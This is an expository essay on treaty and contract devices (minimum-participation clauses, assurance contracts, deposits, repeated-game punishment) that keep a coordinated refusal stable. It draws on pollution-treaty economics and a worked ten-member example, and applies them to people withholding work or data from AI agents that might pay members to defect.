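# Treaty and contract devices that hold a coordinated refusal together

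## The problem: a group that refuses and an outsider who pays members to stop

A refusal coalition is a group whose members have agreed to withhold something from an outsider or to abstain from some activity. Examples include strikes, consumer boycotts, embargoes, and treaties under which countries stop making a harmful chemical. The members refuse because they expect to do better that way than if each accepted the outsider's terms. Even when they are right, the coalition can collapse, because a member who accepts while the others hold out may do better still. If enough members accept, the refusal ends and all of them are worse off.

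Economists, lawyers and diplomats have devised several ways to keep a group's refusal intact when no court or government will enforce its members' promises. Much of the theory comes from work on pollution treaties. A newer application concerns AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks with little supervision and can spend money. A group of people might want to withhold something from these agents, and the agents or their operators might pay individual members to provide it.

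### Free riding and offers to defectors

A refusal can fail without anyone trying to break it. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with professional ice hockey players who went without helmets. One of them had told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, that he did it because the other players did, and that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear one and nobody would mind. In Schelling's general version, people in identical positions each choose between the same two options. The first leaves each person better off, whatever the others do. Yet each person also does better when more of the others choose the second, and there is some number *k* of people who, by choosing the second together, do better than if everyone had chosen the first. Those who stay out of this group do better still, as free riders who benefit from other people's restraint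 without exercising any.

A member can be strongly tempted to leave a group even when no outsider pays it to. A text published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, gives the example of ten identical countries that share a polluted resource. If all ten cut pollution by the amount that is best for the group, each gets 20,000 units of net benefit. If one leaves and the other nine keep cooperating, the leaver gets 32,600 and the nine get 16,600 each. The leaver gains because it avoids the cost of cutting pollution but still benefits from the others' cuts.

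An outsider can also break a refusal by paying members to defect. Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, modelled an outsider who wants to sign up every member of a group. The more members remain unsigned, the better each one's alternative to signing. If the outsider can approach each person only once, it starts by making good offers to several people at the same time. Their acceptance worsens the position of everyone left, and the outsider then approaches the rest one by one with much lower offers, close to the worst alternative any of them could face. If the outsider can return to people who said no, the group can sometimes hold out for a while, but it gives in after a finite time. Genicot and Ray ruled out coordination failure by assumption, so the members' losses do not come from confusion or mistrust.

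A free rider responds to whatever gain is available. An outsider who wants the refusal to end can set the size of that gain and choose which members get it and in what order. A device that copes with free riding may therefore still fail against a determined outsider.

### What people could withhold from AI agents

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, modeled humans and AI as two parties bargaining over a stock of resources. In this model, an AI that does not care about people concedes something to them either because it needs what they supply or because they can damage it if bargaining fails. A refusal coalition relies mainly on the AI's need for what people supply.

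The most obvious thing to withhold is work, especially physical work that software cannot do. People can also withhold data. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) consider journalists, researchers and creative professionals whose output goes into AI systems, as well as ordinary users whose records are used too. Mohseni discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein to give AIs rights to make contracts and hold property, and legislatures could withhold those rights. Owners of chips, data centres and power supplies could refuse access to their equipment, and customers could buy elsewhere.

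People have to refuse jointly because most of them are replaceable individually. Vincent and colleagues argue that because information costs almost nothing to copy, competition drives its price towards zero. Mohseni's more general result is that if the AI can buy an input from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another, and each gets only what it would have had if bargaining failed, however badly the AI needs the input. The exception Mohseni names is a coalition of suppliers that jointly controls the input.

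There is a limit to what people can gain from joint control, though. Mohseni writes θ for the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human cooperation. If people have no other way to make the AI worse off, and it doesn't care about them, it will concede at most a share of 1 − θ of the resources. That is a tenth at θ = 0.9. If θ reaches 1, the AI loses nothing when people refuse to cooperate, so no treaty clause will help. As Mohseni says, the model assumes that θ rises as AI becomes more capable, but new tasks for humans might keep it down. The model also covers AI that remains a tool with no goals of its own. A coalition would then be bargaining with the people who control the AI, and would face much the same problem.

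### What agents could offer

The obvious way to draw members out of a refusal is to offer them income. A website called RentAHuman already lets AI agents hire people for errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes offers of $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place and $5 for photographs, and says the site is probably a gimmick. Even so, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) explains that an agent can search for workers by skill, location and rate, book one, and pay through escrow, which releases the money once the worker has done the task.

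That study found only 303 open listings on 20 February 2026, when the site advertised 539,000 registered workers. That is nearly 1,800 workers per listing, although one listing can hire several people. RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, showed more than 787,000 profiles by the end of the year, but Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, judged the site's success "symbolic for now". Not every buyer is known to be a machine, either. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that the platform labels only some of the accounts behind them as agents or bots. The jobs are errands and stunts, and a payment for abandoning a boycott would be new. Still, the site has many interchangeable people waiting for work, and Mohseni's suppliers have no leverage in that situation.

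YeckehZaare mainly studied the proof that such listings require, which can include revealing one's identity or location or posting in public. An outsider who pays members to defect would presumably want proof too. That could help a coalition, because proof that satisfies the outsider may also expose the defector to the other members.

Agents could also offer cheaper services to those who drop a boycott, such as accounting or legal drafting at a fraction of the usual price. A business may be drawn more by the advantage it would gain over rivals who are still refusing. That advantage is largest for the first firm to defect and shrinks as others follow, so each firm has a reason to defect early.

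### A ten-member example

Suppose a coalition has ten members, and each either refuses or accepts the outsider's terms. Each refusal gives every member 1, including those who accept. A member who accepts also gets 4.5. If *r* of the other nine refuse, a member gets *r* + 1 by refusing and *r* + 4.5 by accepting.

| Others who refuse | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 13.5 |
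| 5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.5 |

Each member gets 10 if all ten refuse and 4.5 if all ten accept, yet accepting is worth 3.5 more than refusing in every row. The first member to accept moves from 10 to 13.5 and takes 1 from each of the nine others, so the group loses 5.5. Each later acceptance also lowers the group's total by 5.5, which brings it from 100 down to 45 once all ten accept.

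Schelling's *k* is 5 here, since five refusers get 5 each, more than the 4.5 they would get if everybody accepted. Members can also gain by defecting together if few enough do so. Four members who leave together while six stay get 10.5 each, but five who leave together get only 9.5 each, less than the 10 they gave up.

The 4.5 represents ordinary terms that are open to everyone. It could also represent the convenience of not going without something, in which case the example describes free riding without an outsider. An outsider trying to break the refusal can raise its offer instead of leaving the terms fixed. Suppose the coalition imposes a fine of 4 units on anyone who accepts. The fine deters a member who stands to gain 3.5, until the outsider raises the offer by 1.

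The example leaves out how real members differ in what they lose by refusing and in how much their refusal matters. It also keeps the gain from accepting the same in every row, so it does not show the race among business rivals to defect first.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

Most of the difficulty would go away if a court would enforce the promise to refuse. The FAO text illustrates this with a prisoners' dilemma, a two-party game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. A large enough penalty for breaking the agreement makes cooperation the better choice for each. Within one country, people and firms can sometimes sign such a contract, but many countries forbid cartels, and an agreement among sellers to withhold supply can look much like one. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask competition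 authorities to clarify or widen the room for joint bargaining by information producers. Between countries the obstacle is more basic, because an injured state can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to defend itself there or to bear a punishment.

The remaining option is a self-enforcing agreement, which each party prefers to keep although nobody compels it. *A theory of self-enforcing agreements* (Telser, 1987) describes each party as weighing the gain from a violation against the future benefits it would lose once the other side found out and ended the agreement. Ending it is the only recourse, and no third party judges whether a violation took place. The prospect of losing those benefits can be a strong deterrent between two parties, but it is weaker among ten. In the example, a defector gains 3.5 at once and would lose 5.5 in every later round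 if the other nine gave up in response. But the nine get 9 each by carrying on without the defector and only 4.5 each by giving up, so their threat to give up is hard to believe.

A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no non-member gains by joining. If *M*(*m*) is a member's payoff when *m* parties belong and *N*(*m*) is a non-member's, these conditions are *M*(*m*) ≥ *N*(*m* − 1) and *N*(*m*) ≥ *M*(*m* + 1). The full coalition in the example fails the first condition because a member gets 10 by staying and 13.5 by leaving. This definition considers one departure at a time. Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, point out that a competing definition is also in use, under which a coalition is stable only if no group of members could do better by breaking away together. The choice of definition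 matters when an outsider can sign up several members at once.

A pivotal member is one whose departure alone would end the refusal. Nobody is pivotal when all ten refuse. If only five refuse, each of them may be pivotal. If one left, the other four would get 4 each by continuing to refuse and 4.5 each by accepting, so they would have reason to give up together. Pivotal members weigh defection differently because they cannot leave and still benefit from the others' refusal.

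Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* distinguishes two forms of defection, staying out of a treaty and joining but then breaking its terms. It argues that free riding can persist even when every country joins and complies, because negotiators who cannot enforce demanding obligations may settle for weak ones, and each party then does too little. Likewise, the members of a group may all sign and keep an agreement that requires them to refuse very little.

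The devices that could change these calculations come from treaties and private contracts. A minimum-participation clause makes obligations binding only once enough parties have joined. Trade measures against non-parties require members to restrict trade with those who have not joined. An assurance contract is a pledge that binds the signer only if enough others sign by a deadline. In one variant, the dominant assurance contract, signers receive a refund bonus if too few people sign. A forfeitable deposit is money or another asset that a member places with a third party and loses by defecting.

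### Evidence about a case that has not occurred

No coalition of people has yet had to hold out against AI agents that pay its members to leave, so the evidence on these devices comes from other settings. Formal models carry over most easily, because the algebra is the same whether a mine owner or software makes the offers. But their results are sensitive to their assumptions. In the treaty models that the FAO text summarises, the number of countries in a stable agreement ranges from none to all, depending on the cost and benefit functions. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) found that when one party contracts with many, the source of inefficiency depends on whether everyone can see the offers or each is private. Software that writes to members individually would be closer to the private case.

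Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. For example, an experimenter can run the same game with and without a deposit and attribute the difference in results to the deposit. Because the sums are usually small and the sessions short, these experiments are better at showing which device works best than how long any device would last against a large payment.

Treaties involve real stakes and last for decades, but their record is hard to interpret. Barrett notes that countries appear to comply very well with international agreements. Custom and reputation may explain this, or countries may sign only agreements to do what they would have done anyway, in which case their compliance is no evidence that treaties can restrain anyone. Trade sanctions raise a similar difficulty. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so if a treaty has never imposed its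 sanctions, they may explain all of the compliance or none of it. Pollution treaties also mainly face free riding, so they provide less evidence about an outsider who pays members to defect.

Strikes and boycotts come closer on that point, because an employer or seller often has good reason to buy members off. But those buyers were human organisations with a limited number of people to do the persuading, whereas AI agents could approach every member at once. Tests of AI agents give direct evidence of how well they bargain and persuade, though the results go out of date quickly as the systems improve. Draft AI treaties and conditional pledges are evidence of which devices their drafters trust, but they cannot show that the trust is justified until one of them is in force and under pressure.

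## How large a coalition can be when no device supports it

Some members of a group would keep refusing even if nobody could fine them, reward them or hold them to a promise. A device has to increase their number or make them harder to buy off. Economists who study pollution treaties have been trying since the early 1990s to work out how many members a coalition can keep without a device, using a definition of stability taken from the theory of cartels.

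### Join or stay out, then act

d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and hold back output to keep the price up, while the rest sell as much as they like at that price. Firms outside the cartel always earn more than firms inside it. That seems to doom the cartel, but a firm that leaves also weakens it, and the price falls. If the lower price costs the firm more than its extra sales bring in, it stays. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that if a finite number of firms have identical costs, some size of cartel is always stable. The size may be very small. In their worked example it is three, whether the industry has four firms or four thousand.

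*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991) and *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applied the idea to pollution. In a two-stage game, each country first decides whether to join an agreement. The members then choose whatever maximises their combined payoff, while every non-member does what is best for itself. Countries can foresee the second stage, so they know what they would get by joining.

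A later review, Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), in *International Environmental Agreements*, sets out the assumptions that all countries decide at the same time, that there is only one agreement to join, and that a country leaving it expects the other members to stay. The review also distinguishes stability from profitability. A coalition is profitable if its members do better than they would with no coalition, and it can easily be profitable without being stable.

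### Why five members hold and six do not

The ten-member refusal from the previous section is a case of the linear game in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1997). A member that refuses gives up the outsider's terms, worth 4.5, and each refusal benefits every member by 1.

Suppose some of the ten join an agreement and the others accept the outsider's terms. Schelling's *k* is 5 here, so the members have a reason to refuse only if there are at least five of them.

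| Members | Each member gets | A member who left would get | Each non-member gets | A non-member who joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.5 | – | – |

If one of five members leaves, the other four stop refusing too, and the leaver ends up with 4.5 instead of 5. If one of six leaves, the remaining five still do better by refusing. The leaver benefits from their refusal and also takes the outsider's terms, so it gets 9.5 instead of the 6 it would get by staying. Every larger coalition fails in the same way. No outsider wants to join the five either, because joining would reduce its payoff from 9.5 to 6.

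The stable size is the cost of refusing divided by the benefit of one refusal to one member, rounded up to a whole number. Technically, coalitions of three or fewer are also stable, because they do nothing and nobody gains or loses by joining them. Karp and Simon (2012) exclude these cases in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* by assuming that an indifferent country joins.

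With five refusing, the group's total is 72.5, halfway between the totals for full acceptance and full refusal. Most of the improvement goes to the non-members. Each of the five would rather be outside, and the model does not determine which people join. Barrett shows that if people choose in turn, the early ones decline and leave the last to join.

Each of the five members stays because the refusal would end if any one of them left, which also makes the coalition easy to break. A member gets 5 by staying and 4.5 by leaving, so an outsider can end the refusal by offering one member slightly more than 0.5 to leave.

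### The coalition of three

Many refusals come in degrees. People can withhold some of their hours or data, much as countries can cut pollution by different amounts. Each further cut usually costs more than the one before. In the standard model of this, the cost rises with the square of the effort, and the stable coalition has three members.

*On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a review of the theory, gives a short derivation of the limit. Let *x* be what a country does beyond what it would have done alone. This costs it *kx*²/2, and each unit is worth *v* to every other country. A coalition of *m* members takes all its members' benefits into account, so each sets *x* = (*m* − 1)*v*/*k*. In units of *v*²/*k*, a member's payoff is then (*m* − 1)²/2. If it leaves, the other *m* − 1 members reduce their effort slightly, and it gets (*m* − 1)(*m* − 2) for doing nothing extra. Staying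 is at least as good only if (*m* − 1)/2 ≥ *m* − 2, which means *m* ≤ 3. Both *v* and *k* drop out, so the limit stays the same if cutting pollution costs less or brings greater benefits.

The ten polluting countries in the FAO text follow this pattern. Each gets 3,800 with no agreement. A third country that joins two others gets 4,600, the same as it would get outside. A fourth would get 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. When one of four members leaves, the other three reduce their cuts from 160 units each to 120. This response is too mild to keep the fourth member in, and much milder than in the linear game, where cooperation ends when one of five members leaves.

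Three countries out of ten achieve about 12 percent of the possible gain. Three out of a hundred would achieve about 0.1 percent, according to a formula in Karp and Simon. The result is not limited to squared costs. Finus (2004) notes in *Modesty pays* that the number of signatories is small for many payoff functions.

### Large coalitions with little to gain

In the linear game, the stable coalition can be large only when cooperation brings little gain. The table below shows the ten-member example at different costs of refusing, with gains measured relative to the outcome in which everybody accepts.

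| Cost of refusing | Stable coalition | Group's gain if all ten refuse | Group's gain from the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 55 | 27.5 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 13.5 |

When people give up a lot by refusing, a few of them cannot gain from it, so the coalition needs more members before it acts at all, and each of them is pivotal. But the same loss uses up most of the gain. An outsider who improves its terms for everyone can therefore make the stable coalition larger but less valuable. Once the terms are worth more than 10, no coalition of ten people can do better by refusing them.

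Barrett gives more extreme cases. With a cost of 149 and a benefit of 1, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, and each then gains 1. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, at most two countries can, although each of 150 cooperating countries would gain 446. The 1994 paper had reached a similar conclusion from two different models: agreements do little when many countries share a resource. Many countries may still sign if acting together adds little to what each would do alone. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* explains the wide membership of the ozone treaty this way.

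If a large refusal holds together without a supporting device, its size isn't evidence that it achieves much. Its members may be giving up almost as much as they gain, or they may be people who would have refused anyway.

### Punishing defectors in later rounds

Telser's deterrent was the loss of future benefits, but the game described so far is played only once. If the same countries play it repeatedly, they can threaten to stop cooperating for good once any country defects. In the FAO text's model with squared costs, this threat deters any single country from defecting, however many countries there are, provided that a payoff in the next round is worth at least half as much as the same payoff now.

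As in the ten-member example, the threat hurts those who carry it out. After a defection, all the countries would do better to forgive it and start again, and since they can meet and talk, they probably would. A potential defector knows this, so Barrett allows only punishments that survive renegotiation, meaning that the punishing countries must not all prefer to call them off.

A strategy called Getting-Even can meet this condition. A country cooperates unless it has defected less often than some other country. In a refusal coalition, a member who accepts once must then refuse alone for a round while all the others accept, after which everyone refuses again. In a group of five with the payoffs of the example, the defector gains 3.5 in the first round and loses 4 in the next, when it gets 1 instead of 5. The other four get 5.5 each during the punishment, more than the 5 they get from a full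 refusal, so they are willing to punish. In a group of ten, the others would still get 5.5 each by punishing but 10 each by forgiving, so they would forgive and the threat would fail.

The largest group that can keep everyone refusing this way has five members, the same number as in the two-stage game. Barrett also considered letting only some members punish, which would do less damage, but this does not help because the members who had to keep refusing during the punishment would want to end it.

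The two-stage game assumes that members keep their word once they have joined. In the linear game, this assumption doesn't change the limit on coalition size, because a member that cheats can at worst act as it would have acted outside the agreement. A punishment that deters leaving therefore also deters cheating.

Repetition helps in some cases. With constant costs and diminishing benefits, no agreement is stable in the two-stage game, but the FAO text finds that 67 countries can cooperate fully in the repeated version. If the cost falls from 0.99 to 0.65, the maximum rises to 102 countries, but a measure of the gains falls from 0.49 to 0.21, so the largest coalitions again have the least to gain.

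The importance of renegotiation is disputable. Harstad also models compliance under the threat of a permanent return to no cooperation. In that case, a larger coalition can sustain a given level of effort more easily because each member has more to lose. Barrett grants that his assumption fits diplomats better than firms that cooperate illegally and cannot negotiate openly. Thousands of strangers in a boycott could not easily meet to forgive a defector, though they would also have trouble organising the punishment. They might not even notice the defection, and in Harstad's model members can demand less of one another when defection is less likely to be detected.

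### Other cost curves

Karp and Simon challenged the small coalition sizes by asking how far they depend on the formulas economists had chosen. A country that joins a coalition loses by raising its own effort to the members' level, but gains because the larger coalition then does more. If the cost of each extra unit of effort rises at a steady or increasing rate, the gain is too small to attract a fourth member. This holds when benefits are proportional to total effort and a country acting alone would find at least the first unit worth its cost.

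But the cost of an extra unit can also level off, for example when countries switch to a new technology. One more member may then lead the whole coalition to do much more, and a coalition of any size can be stable. This disproves the view that large gains always mean small coalitions, but it gives less reason to expect large coalitions in practice. For all ten countries to join in the version with squared costs, the curve for the cost of an extra unit has to become at least 64 times flatter just beyond the effort that a nine-member coalition would choose. The coalition of three also remains stable, and Karp and Simon warn that large coalitions may depend sensitively on particular values.

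### Members who look ahead

A country that leaves in the two-stage game expects nobody to follow. Harstad describes what happens if it considers later departures too, assuming that countries can leave but never return. With squared costs, a coalition of three is stable but one of four is not. A member of a five-country coalition therefore knows that if it leaves, another will follow and only three will remain. It prefers to stay, so a coalition of five is stable. By the same reasoning, so is a coalition of eight.

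Farsighted members of the ten-member refusal would all keep refusing. If one of the ten leaves, the remaining nine are unstable, as are eight, seven and six, so departures continue until five are left. The original leaver then gets 9.5 instead of 10. Members gain only 0.5 by staying, however, and the first to leave gets 13.5 until the others follow. If the others are slow to follow, or if the outsider pays a little extra, leaving is again the better choice.

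Separate agreements may also do better than a single one. Carraro and Siniscalco report that when countries can form rival agreements, several coalitions usually emerge. Three coalitions of three among the FAO's ten countries would achieve about 36 percent of the possible gain, three times as much as one such coalition. Harstad cites work by Asheim and colleagues in which two agreements can leave every country better off than a single global treaty.

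In the ten-member example, two groups of five would keep everybody refusing. If a member left one group, the other four in it would each get 9 by refusing and 9.5 by accepting, so they would accept. The leaver would also get 9.5, which is less than 10. An outsider could still undo the arrangement by paying slightly more than 0.5 to one person in each group.

### Investment and the length of an agreement

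In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, Battaglini and Harstad (2016) got larger coalitions by adding investment in green technology to the model. A country that has built wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the next agreement will require larger cuts from it. Countries foresee this and invest too little before each negotiation. A long agreement avoids the problem, and members sign one if every country they expected has joined. If a country stays out, the rest may sign for a single period and wait for it to join the next agreement. They invest little in the meantime, which also hurts the free rider.

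The effect can be large but depends heavily on costs. If countries value a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now, the formulas in Harstad allow a coalition of up to 21 members when investment is as costly, on the model's scale, as doing without energy, but only four when it is twice as costly. The order of moves also matters. According to the review, when Eichner and Kollenbach changed it so that short agreements no longer discouraged investment, the coalition was small again.

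Battaglini and Harstad's model has a more basic limitation for a group with no enforcer. In the model, members can bind themselves to emission limits for as long as an agreement lasts, which the members of a refusal coalition may be unable to do.

### Unequal members and smaller demands

Real members differ in how much they lose by refusing, and those with the most at stake could pay others to join. In the ten-member example, five refusers could each pay 0.7 to give a sixth member 3.5. The sixth would then get 9.5, the same as by staying out, and each of the five would get 5.3 instead of 5. But any of the original five could then leave and collect 9.5 while the remaining five carried on. Carraro and Siniscalco stress this problem. Payments can enlarge a coalition, but the countries that make them have to be committed to staying, so the agreement is only partly self-enforcing.

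They add that this condition is weaker when countries differ. But Harstad reports that differences often shrink the coalition, and that very large differences may make a big coalition impossible without payments.

A coalition can also grow by asking less of its members. Harstad shows that, in the model with squared costs, a coalition can have up to 1 + 2/*w* members if they give one another's interests a weight *w* between 0 and 1 when they settle how much each will do. The limit is three members at *w* = 1 and nine at *w* = 1/4. Each member makes the same effort in both cases, so with nine members their total effort is three times as large.

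Harstad links a low *w* to the Paris climate agreement's procedure, in which each country proposes its own contribution, and thinks this may help explain why so many joined. Members have to stick to that procedure even though, once nine have joined, they would all gain by agreeing to do more. If they did agree to do more, each would have a reason to leave. The approach also requires something that people can withhold in part, so it can't support an all-or-nothing refusal.

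## Conditional obligations in theory: minimum-participation clauses, assurance contracts and deposits

In the ten-member example, five people keep refusing without any device because each of them is pivotal. A minimum-participation clause makes each member of a larger coalition pivotal too, because they all promise in advance to stop refusing if their number falls below a threshold, even if they would then prefer to continue.

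### Making more members pivotal

Suppose the ten agree to refuse only as long as all ten remain in the agreement. Each gets 10 while it lasts. If one leaves, the obligation to refuse lapses, everyone accepts the outsider's terms, and the leaver gets 4.5 like the rest. Without the clause, the leaver would have got 13.5, so the clause turns a gain of 3.5 from leaving into a loss of 5.5.

| Members required | Each member gets | A member who left would get | Each non-member gets | Group's total |
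|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 72.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 89 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.5 | – | 100 |

With a threshold of eight, two people can free ride. Each of them gets 12.5 by staying out and would get 9 by joining. The eight members stay because if one left, everybody would get 4.5. If all ten had signed, two would have a reason to drop out, but a third would not.

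Many treaties use such a clause only to decide when they first come into force. This gives countries a reason to join, but if a later departure does not release the other members, the leaver gains 3.5 again. To deter departures, the clause has to release everyone whenever membership drops below the threshold. Modelers often ignore this difference because they assume that countries keep their commitments once they have joined.

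### Why free riders vote for a clause

Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, asked why countries that expect to free ride would agree to a clause that makes free riding harder. They added a first stage to the usual two-stage game, in which the countries set the minimum number of members and can foresee how many will sign. Each country then decides whether to sign, and finally chooses its policy. Carraro and colleagues found that some countries sign and others do not, and that the clause holds the signers together. All the countries may support the clause, including those that do not intend to sign.

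In the ten-member example, five people refuse if there is no clause. A clause that raises the number to eight increases a member's payoff from 5 to 8 and a non-member's from 9.5 to 12.5, so people who would have refused anyway and people who are sure to stay out each gain 3. Only the three people whom the clause brings in do worse, moving from 9.5 to 8. If nobody knows yet who those three will be, each person can expect an average of 8.9 with the clause and 7.25 without it, so everyone has a reason to vote for it.

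By the same calculation, the ten should require everyone to join, which gives each of them a payoff of 10. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a later paper, predicts that voters will choose the efficient number of members and a coalition of that size will form. But a person who is confident of being the one left out would vote to require only nine members, and get a payoff of 13.5.

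Requiring everyone to join is also risky, because a country that intends to join may fail to do so. In *Designing International Environmental Agreements under Participation Uncertainty*, Mao (2017) considers how this can happen, for example when an interest group blocks ratification or a new leader reverses the decision. In Mao's example, each of five countries gets 18 without cooperation and 50 if all five cooperate. If each has a 10 percent chance of dropping out, all five remain only 59 percent of the time, and a rule that requires all five gives each country an expected payoff of 36.9. At 20 percent, the expected payoff falls to 28.5. A four-of-five rule then gives 35.9, and all five countries choose to sign because each knows that another may drop out.

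The best rule Mao finds for the 10 percent case is graduated. Each country cuts pollution by 10 units if all five take part, by 6.44 if four do and by 3.61 if three do. With fewer than three, each cuts only the 2 units it would have cut anyway. The expected payoff is 42.8. A milder response protects members when someone drops out by accident, but it also weakens the deterrent against leaving deliberately. A coalition whose refusal is all-or-nothing cannot use a graduated rule, so it has to choose a threshold.

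### When nine would go ahead without the tenth

The clause relies on a threat that members may not want to carry out. Suppose the agreement binds its members only if all ten people join, and nine have joined but the tenth declines. The nine get 4.5 each if they apply the clause, but 9 each if they waive it and refuse anyway. All nine gain from the waiver, so requiring unanimous consent would not prevent it. If the agreement banned amendments, they could abandon it and write a new one for nine. A tenth person who foresees this will stay out and get 13.5.

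One of the nine can then do the same. The other eight would get 8 by carrying on, still more than 4.5, so they would waive the clause too. This can continue until five are left, when one more departure would end the refusal. Members who always waive the clause when it suits them therefore end up with the same coalition of five they would have had without it. A clause requiring only five of the ten members would be credible, but those five would hold together anyway.

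The FAO's ten polluting countries have the same problem. Under a clause requiring all ten to participate, a country that leaves loses 16,200 instead of gaining 12,600. But the other nine would each get 16,600 if they kept cooperating and only 3,800 if they applied the clause. Barrett's objection to punishments in repeated games applies here too, and it is most serious for large coalitions because they lose the most by ending cooperation.

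The nine refusers could instead pay the tenth to join. The tenth would want at least 3.5, and the nine would gain 1 each, or 9 in total, so both sides could benefit from a deal. But everyone would then want to be the last to sign, and negotiations could stall while each waited for the others.

Some groups may be able to resist waiving the clause. A group that expects to make many such agreements might enforce the clause once to show that it is serious. People who signed a boycott pledge separately might be unable to organise a second pledge after the first failed. A farsighted holdout may also join because it expects others to stay out too if it does. In each case the group's circumstances make the threat credible, and the wording of the clause cannot change those circumstances.

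### Assurance contracts and the fear that others won't sign

An assurance contract applies the same kind of condition to people who sign one by one. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike to stop a flood. A person who helps build it loses 100 if the others do not help. If they do, that person gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home. People may therefore stay home because they fear wasting their effort or because they hope to free ride.

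A mayor can remove the first reason by promising to start work only if enough people turn up, since nobody then risks losing 100. The second reason remains unless the mayor's condition is that everyone turns up. Nobody can then get 950 by staying at home, because the town would not build the dike.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, studied a version in which people can contribute any amount towards a streetlight. A collector buys the light if the contributions cover its cost and otherwise returns them. If the light is worth more to the group than it costs, people can share the cost so that nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. When their contributions exactly cover the cost, nobody gains by giving less, because any reduction would prevent the purchase.

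But everyone giving nothing is also an equilibrium, meaning that no one could gain by changing their own choice alone. Suppose a light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two people. If one gives nothing, the other would have to pay 1 for a light worth 0.6 to them, so they cannot gain by contributing. Likewise, if a refusal contract takes effect only when all ten people sign, a person who thinks somebody else will not sign has nothing to gain by signing. Tabarrok notes that a contract requiring all of 25 people to sign has more than 33 million equilibria, only one of which produces the public good.

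Bagnoli and Lipman argue that the unsuccessful equilibria depend on implausible behaviour. The light is worth at most 0.6 to each person, so neither should offer more than that, and an offer below 0.4 from the other cannot get it built. A somewhat larger offer might, and the collector returns it if it fails. Once they exclude unreasonable offers and require each person's choice to remain sensible when others may make small mistakes, the light gets built in every remaining equilibrium.

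This argument assumes that signing does not in itself make a person worse off. Suppose that in the refusal example it lowers the signer's payoff by 0.1, perhaps because the outsider treats known signers less well. Before that loss, signing gains a person 5.5 if all nine others sign and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that all nine will sign is above about 1.8 percent. If the nine decide independently and are equally likely to sign, each must be at least about 64 percent likely to sign for the chance to be that high. A more pessimistic person stays out, and if everyone is that pessimistic, nobody signs, which confirms their expectations.

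Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows how much everyone else values the light. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, since people who are unsure may offer less and accept a greater risk of failure. The refund may matter less than the theory implies. In a laboratory game, *No Refund, No Problem* (2025) found that automatic refunds increased contributions only slightly.

The contract also works less well if the group can obtain part of what it wants. Suppose each of two people values a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, while one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth building, but if the two people contribute the full 2.3, at least one of them pays more than 1. That person can give 1 less and lose only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to them. Bagnoli and Lipman suggest collecting for one light at a time. Similarly, if a refusal agreement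 imposes a mild obligation at eight members and a stricter one at ten, a member who leaves a group of ten loses only the benefit of the stricter obligation.

### Paying signers when the contract fails

Tabarrok proposed the dominant assurance contract to deal with pessimism. The organiser promises signers a refund bonus, so even a person who expects the contract to fail has a reason to sign.

In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), a public good is worth $100 to each person, and each would pay $80 for it. Suppose the project needs all ten people in a group to sign, and the organiser pays each signer a $5 bonus if anyone declines. If the other nine sign, the tenth gains $20 by signing and nothing by declining, because the project would not go ahead. If any of the others declines, the tenth gains $5 by signing and nothing by declining. Signing is therefore a dominant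 choice, one that is best whatever the others do.

The next table applies this to the ten-member refusal, with a bonus of 0.5 and a signing cost of 0.1.

| What the other nine do | Payoff from signing | Payoff from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| At least one does not | 4.9 | 4.5 |

The bonus can be small as long as it is larger than the cost of signing. In theory, everyone signs and the organiser never pays it. Tabarrok compares this with a guarantee to bank depositors, which can prevent a run on the bank and so is never paid out. In practice, organisers pay bonuses about a third of the time, according to Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. An organiser of the ten-member refusal would need up to 4.5 units in reserve, enough to pay nine signers.

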